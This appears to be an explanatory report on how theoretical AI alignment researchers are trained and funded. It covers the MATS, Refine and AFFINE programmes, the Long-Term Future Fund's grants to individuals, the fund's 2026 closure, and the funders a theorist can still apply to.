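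Not all the physicists at ILIAD wanted the role that Wentworth gave them. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise the conference, was flattered by the praise but uneasy about seeing it drawn into an "alignment culture war". He defended several kinds of mainstream research, including debate, and warned that sweeping dismissals made it harder to argue for theory. He expected any useful results from theory to come through engaging with ordinary work on real systems. One reply made a better argument for the conceptual route than the claim that everyone else is wasting their time. It accepted that mainstream research was valuable but said that far more people were already doing it, so an additional researcher would contribute more in theory.

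### MATS and the apprenticeship model

Several programmes have tried to teach alignment research, and MATS is the best known. According to MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026), its autumn fellowship was to run from 28 September to 4 December 2026 in Berkeley and London. Fellows get a stipend of $5,000 a month, housing, meals and $8,000 a month for computing, though theorists would have little use for the computing money.

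MATS works like an apprenticeship, so someone who wants to learn theory there needs a theorist as a mentor. Wentworth has taught a group this way. Johannes Mayer, who has also tried to teach alignment research, considers Wentworth the only person to have thought seriously about how to teach it and then tried his ideas on a fairly large scale. But Mayer felt that Wentworth tried to teach only a fraction of the necessary skills.

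Apprentices also tend to absorb their mentor's view of the problem, which is why the guide doesn't count them as independent.

### Refine

Adam Shimi designed a programme in 2022 to avoid this, hosted by the AI safety company Conjecture. The company's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) lists some "misguided requirements" that put people off conceptual research, including an ML background, mastery of mathematics and philosophy, and knowledge of all the previous literature. Shimi thought that much good conceptual work used only basic mathematics, nearly the opposite of what Wentworth wrote two years later.

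The programme, Refine, ran from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. It paid five participants a stipend and covered their travel and housing. Shimi selected participants first for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, and last for understanding of alignment. Two of the five already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

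They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people come to know anything about alignment. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed each one's assumptions and failings with Shimi, and either developed it or wrote it up and started again. Shimi acted as a general critic, so that nobody had to adopt a specialist's agenda.

Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi judges that none of the five participants reached that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found an opportunity in field-building, and one felt the need to learn more before working on alignment directly. Together they had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. All five said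 they would highly recommend Refine and that it had helped them more than what they would otherwise have done.

Shimi blamed himself for part of the failure. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist sites, so he had no real chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants were strong in the traits he now considered essential, such as generating their own ideas and tolerating the emotional and material strain of independent work, but each needed to improve in at least one. He also wished he had begun with a survey of the field and exercises in finding flaws in people's models of alignment.

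He decided not to run it again, partly because doing it properly would take more effort and partly because MATS and other programmes were growing. He had also come to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation, and he had his own plan for working on that question.

Five people are too few to show much. If a programme like this succeeded with 30 per cent of its participants, a group of five would still contain no successes about one time in six. There was no comparison group, so the participants' belief that they gained more than they would have elsewhere is a guess. Some of them had worked in alignment before, so the programme may have contributed little to their good understanding of it at the end. Shimi also judged them within weeks of the programme's end, though a new agenda might take years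 to develop. Refine's results still make it hard to believe that three months of general coaching reliably produces original agendas. They don't test Wentworth's standard, because Shimi wasn't selecting for technical depth.

### AFFINE

The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in the Czech countryside in April and May 2026, wanted newcomers to understand the alignment problem deeply. They did not expect participants to produce new research, which is harder to do but easier to measure. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), they asked for $179,520 to run the seminar, which a private funder paid for. They looked for people with strong technical skills in almost any field, from mathematics and technical philosophy to finance, and did not require any knowledge of AI safety.

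Before the seminar, Mayer objected that the proposal didn't explain how to make someone good at alignment research. He said the people he had taught would not seriously attempt the hard problems. They turned instead to an easier side issue, or to reading and mathematics, because learning linear algebra may be difficult but the path is clear. In Mayer's view, the study that Wentworth considers indispensable can therefore be a way to avoid the hard problems. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the seminar, replied that people first need to know which approaches fail and why. He planned to teach the research skills too, but didn't expect most people to acquire them. Mayer later joined as a mentor, as did Linda Linsefors, one of Refine's five participants.

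Thirty people attended, most of them with a substantial background in science or mathematics. Good mentors are scarce, so participants did much of the teaching. They used an app to mark the topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them. The organisers had promised not to judge participants on output, but at first many tried to produce results anyway. One participant recalled that halfway through the month the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop, because participants were paying far too much attention to visible output. The organisers concluded that nobody believes such a promise, and that it worked better to say plainly that they wanted ambitious theory and nothing that anyone could finish in a month.

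In a survey, participants rated AFFINE 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. A month later, they were still in touch with about seven people from the seminar on average. Several had come to work on governance or public communication and told the organisers that the seminar was much more useful to them than governance events.

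These scores show that people who chose to spend a month discussing alignment were glad they had. The organisers say they can't measure whether participants learned to think more freely, but they offer the number of filled whiteboards as a sign that they did. A better test would have been to give attendees and similar applicants who missed out the same unfamiliar alignment proposals, and compare how many flaws each group found. The organisers could have done this because AFFINE had so many applicants that it added an online version.

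They have scheduled a second seminar for January 2027, with a clearer introduction to the hard problems, fewer planned activities and more time at the whiteboards. They also hope to start a longer fellowship, which they had wanted to add to the first seminar for about ten of its participants. AFFINE's request for preparation funding lists studying Wentworth's MATS programme as one of the next steps.

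## Long-Term Future Fund grants to individuals, and the case against working alone

Programmes like Refine and AFFINE last only a few weeks or months. Someone who wants to spend years on a theoretical problem needs an income throughout, and between 2017 and 2026 many independent alignment researchers got theirs from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). One of the fund's managers could hardly think of another funder that had supported as many.

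### The hits-based argument

A fund that pays people to think about unsolved problems should expect most of its grantees to produce little. Suppose it gives 20 researchers $50,000 each, and each has a 5 per cent chance of producing something the donors would have paid $5 million for. Each grant is worth $250,000 on average, five times its cost, even though the fund should expect 19 of the 20 to fail.

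If each of 20 grants has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 36 per cent. With 100 grants, it falls to 0.6 per cent. A hits-based funder therefore has to make many grants, and donors can't conclude much from one bad year. The argument for hits-based funding is also hard to test, because a fund whose grantees had no chance of success would look much the same for a while. The 5 per cent figure is a guess, and people in alignment often disagree about whether a particular result was a success.

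The averages are also less reassuring to a researcher than to the fund, because the fund can spread its risk over hundreds of people and a researcher has only one career.

### Growth, then a shortage of money

Most of the money in the Long-Term Future Fund's first two rounds went to established organisations, according to Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). New managers, including Oliver Habryka, then made more grants and more speculative ones, some of which drew scathing comments. The fund spent $1.4 million in 2020 and hoped to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). That summer, the managers replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021*.

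*December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists 34 grantees who shared about $2.1 million for the second half of 2021. The fund's managers accepted 54 per cent of applications, not counting those they rejected at first sight. The grants ranged from $4,800 for a recent physics graduate to study how quickly AI might advance to $305,000 for a summer fellowship that paired people from other disciplines with alignment mentors. Wentworth received $50,000 for six months of general research, and a man who wanted to be his apprentice received $45,000 for nine months. Habryka, who assessed that man's application, wrote that he had little information about the applicant but was excited about more people working with Wentworth.

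The fund grew quickly after that. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, totaling about $9.1 million. Most of its managers worked on it for only a few hours a week, and applicants waited an average of 54 days for an answer, although half heard within about a month.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and effective altruism lost one of its largest sources of money. The LTFF's managers raised their standard for grants, and estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier that year. By July 2023 they had just under $1 million left, about a month's spending. They paused roughly the lowest-rated 40 per cent of the applications that had met the higher standard.

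Some applicants didn't know about the hold. One had emailed twice in four months without an answer. AI Safety Support, an organisation that advised newcomers, ran out of money while it waited for a decision. The person running it learned only afterwards that the fund had been short of cash. Wentworth guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers to the Hamming questions got funded, but that was in 2021, when more money was available.

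Over its lifetime the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000. Many went to organisations or to work on other risks, such as pandemics.

### What became of the grantees

Sempere wanted to see how much an outsider could learn from public information about what grantees had achieved. He chose the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds so that every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each one on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and rated the results against expectations.

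| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected, and they accounted for 41 per cent of the money. Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which matches his figures if the total also includes five grants, worth $195,000, that he didn't rate because of possible conflicts of interest. The rate disappointed him at first, but he thought it might mean the managers were taking about the right amount of risk.

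The hits-based argument depends on how large the successes are, which a success rate doesn't measure. One grant that Sempere counted as a success gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment. The average views on his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere couldn't tell whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher or a donor.

The largest share of the money went to grantees Sempere could find very little about. He at first took this as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of them, he learned they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He kept most of the individual assessments private to spare people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. As a result, readers can't tell from his table how independent researchers did compared with video makers or community organisers.

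Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluated the LTFF two years later. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the fund for its strong applicants and its sound basic process for choosing among them, but criticized it for recording its reasoning poorly and replying slowly. Giving What We Can was judging the fund as a place to donate, so it concentrated on how the managers chose grantees rather than on what the grantees later did. In the same year, the managers said they were evaluating their grants to people learning new skills and would eventually publish the results, but no such evaluation seems to have appeared before the fund closed.

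### Hobbhahn's paradox

Marius Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* (2022) describes an apparent paradox, in which working independently seems to make sense for few people. Independent researchers have to set their own agenda, discipline themselves and notice their own mistakes. Organisations usually want to hire people who can do all this. People who can't do it yet are unlikely to do good research alone, and would learn from a supervisor in a doctorate or a company.

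Hobbhahn also describes how a typical funded project goes wrong. The physicist from the earlier example might get six months' pay to find out which variables inside a system represent its surroundings. She makes some progress, then finds that her method fails for anything as complicated as a cell. She narrows the project to one bacterium, and later to one receptor on its surface. In the fifth month she gets a partial result. When the money runs out, she posts what she has, receives a few kind comments, feels dissatisfied and moves on.

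The proposal was plausible to a grantmaker with a general knowledge of alignment, and each cut made sense at the time, but a supervisor might have told her in the first month that the plan was too ambitious, or in the third that she should drop it. Hobbhahn advises independent researchers to arrange some of this supervision themselves by showing a two- or three-page plan to someone more experienced before they begin, finding collaborators, and committing to publish even if nothing works. He thinks joining a programme is almost certainly better than working alone if its research focus overlaps with the researcher's interests.

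Hobbhahn allows several exceptions to the paradox. Students can take on a safety project alongside their main research, and people between jobs can use a grant to prepare for the next one. Others don't want a full-time job, or can't find one because there are too few. One commenter had become independent because he didn't want to move to another city and hardly any organisation would hire him remotely. Hobbhahn's last main exception is a researcher whose agenda no existing group is pursuing, and he calls Wentworth a very good example. He thinks such people should eventually mentor others, since an agenda worth funding is probably worth more than one person's time.

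This last exception covers most of agent foundations. A skilled theorist may have nobody to work for, so the lack of a job offer is weaker evidence of low skill in a theorist than in someone who trains neural networks. The other half of the paradox is harder to answer, since a lack of employers doesn't make an unskilled theorist better at research. Hobbhahn suggests that such people decide whether they want to produce something new or to learn, because many who ask him about independent research turn out to want to learn. Another commenter had tried to be original from the start without knowing enough to tell what was new, got discouraged, and put off doing more for a long time.

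If projects so often shrink, a proposal is a poor guide to what a grant will pay for. That is a reason to fund people rather than projects, and to let them change direction as they learn. Evan Hubinger used this reasoning for Wentworth's $50,000 grant, which was more open-ended than the earlier ones. He thought Wentworth was experienced enough for general research to be worth funding. Sempere's review gives this some support, since grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seem to have done significantly better.

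But newcomers don't have that record. Sempere suggests a model in which people work for free at first and get paid once they have shown they can do the work, though he says it has drawbacks. It favours people with savings or, like Steve Byrnes, a job that leaves them some free time.

### Feedback, money and the next job

Daniel Eth described three more dangers in one of the LTFF's payout reports, in a passage quoted on the EA Forum's *Independent research* page. He worried most that a lone researcher's work could drift so far from the field's actual concerns that it was worth almost nothing. Lone researchers also get little feedback on their projects or skills, and their work gets less attention than equally good work from an organisation, whose staff share it. The researcher Eth was assessing had avoided the first danger, but he thought many people who would have valued her work didn't know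 about it. He recommended that she post more unfinished work to get more feedback and attention.

Posting on a forum connects a researcher to the field, but the field itself may be cut off from other disciplines. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a parallel system in which young researchers can get training, find funding and publish work without leaving the AI safety community. A theorist who writes only for LessWrong could get plenty of comments and still never meet a statistician who would have recognised the problem. Wentworth's advice that physicists form their own community would only partly solve this, since they would still be reading one another's work.

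The pay is modest and uncertain. The fund's managers commonly offered new grantees about 70 per cent of what they might have earned in industry, often for only six months, so a researcher could spend much of a grant preparing to apply for the next. Even established theorists have this problem. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a researcher reports being out of work for a little over a month and losing much of the year's research time, first to the decision process that led to leaving and then to grant applications and a job search. The researcher set up a page for monthly donations but didn't expect it to become the main source of income, though being paid directly by readers would be better than regularly justifying the work to funders.

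Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes his four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. Thanks to Paul Christiano, a leading figure in the field, he had funding for nine months of 2019 and early 2020. He later applied for more, and announced in March 2020 that he was leaving. He puts funding first among the requirements for independent research because it makes all the others possible. He doesn't complain about how anyone treated him, and he urges readers to stay in the field.

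People who do keep going may find no job to move into. A researcher who had found a full-time post argued in a forum discussion that organisations could hire only a few people a year, while training programmes kept producing more candidates, so independent research had become the default for the rest. The researcher considered this a poor way to produce senior researchers, who learn from experienced colleagues, and argued that without more senior researchers nobody would found the organisations that could hire everyone else. A couple of unsuccessful years alone also looks worse on a CV than a mediocre doctorate, which at least ends with a title.

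Others in the discussion were less worried. One said that grants for independent alignment research were still fairly easy to get compared with places on doctoral programmes, many of which accept fewer than 10 per cent of applicants. This person also guessed that the best junior researchers would be ready to lead a team after a year or two. In a separate discussion, a defender of independent work said that most of the best alignment research came from individuals and groups of three or four. The defender conceded that organisations get steadier output from their staff, but thought that much of it made AI more capable instead of safer. Nobody in either discussion had measured any of this.

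The LTFF's managers disagreed with a critic about whether a doctorate was the safer choice. One of them thought independent research was a trap for certain people and called for some caution in funding it, but was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school. The critic replied that a doctorate takes five to ten times as long as a typical grant, so the fund should be five to ten times as careful about paying for one. The manager answered that the risk doesn't grow in proportion to the time, because many students who are a bad fit leave early.

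Independents can leave early too, and the end of a six-month grant is a natural time to decide. The critic proposed telling every grantee that they could stop and return the rest of the money. A doctorate offers years of pay and a supervisor, which address independents' two main complaints. Its main disadvantage for a theorist, as Wentworth told Filan, is that universities reward whatever is easy to publish.

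### Why the managers closed the fund

Caleb Parikh, who headed the LTFF, gives the reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, published in August 2026. When the fund started, few others were making grants for AI safety. By 2026 several funders had large programmes, and donors were asking how to give away billions of dollars earned by employees of AI companies. Parikh thought that, more than extra hours of reading applications, the field needed people who could notice important ideas others had overlooked. He thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this because they spend so little time on research or on building organisations. He and the other managers also had work they considered more valuable.

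His remaining reason, which bears directly on independent researchers, is that the LTFF was legally part of a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Parikh writes that most grants caused no difficulty, but many of those he was most excited about were legally complex, such as grants to individuals. These took a disproportionate amount of time and put the charity at risk, and he found himself limiting what he would consider.

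By 2021, the managers had recommended Wentworth's $50,000 grant to a private funder because such general research might include work a charity couldn't pay for. They did the same with a grant for independent study, since the public benefit of studying is sometimes hard to prove. The freedom to follow a problem wherever it leads attracts people to independent research, but it also made that research awkward to fund.

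The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. The managers kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applicants and a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The remaining $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh didn't want the new team to inherit the old name because he thought the LTFF's record reflected the judgement of particular people. One reader supported the arrangement but warned that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

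### Where a theorist can apply now

| Funder | Terms for an individual | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | Always open; first quarterly report promised by the end of the year |
| Lightcone Commons | No fixed size; most countries | First recommendations due about 23 October; next due about 23 January 2027 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Considers individuals through Lightcone Commons | Offered about $2 million for the first Commons round |
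| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million, normally through a host organisation | Closed, with no similar round likely in 2026 |

Oliver Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a platform that brings several funders together. Evaluators rank the applications, and each funder decides which evaluators to trust and with how much money. If two funders giving away $10 million and $5 million both want to support a theorist who needs $90,000, they pay $60,000 and $30,000 respectively. No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make. This should help people with unusual theoretical ideas, because they need to convince only one evaluator whom a funder has trusted with money, instead of a committee. The first evaluators included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

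The platform also avoids part of the legal problem. Its staff decide whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if it does, arrange for a charity to handle the money. Some of the funders can pay for work that doesn't qualify. Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, but the results, including how much went to theorists or to individuals, don't appear to be public yet.

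The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Parikh also runs, took part in that round, and some of the LTFF's former managers still make grants through it. Several of the people who would have read a theorist's application to the LTFF may therefore read an application to Lightcone Commons.

The Transformative AI Fund is closer to the LTFF in form. EA Funds gives it a full-time team, and anyone can apply without an introduction. Parikh says it can still make legally awkward grants and the charity is working on easier procedures for them. But its launch announcement argues that the field has plenty of ways to train people and too few organisations for them to join. Individuals are welcome, but someone who wants to think alone for a year fits that argument less well than someone who wants to found an organisation. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, that charity has not yet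 evaluated the new fund.

The Alignment Project had the most money for research, but it suited lone newcomers least. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the second stage and 60 won a share of £27 million. The successful projects covered mathematics, learning theory and economics, and one team included economists from Yale and MIT. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) said that theory and experiment counted equally and that independent researchers could apply, usually with a host organisation to manage the grant. But the institute normally paid monthly in arrears, wouldn't pay for training, and warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. It had planned to open another round in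 the summer of 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now directs researchers to its future academic grants instead.
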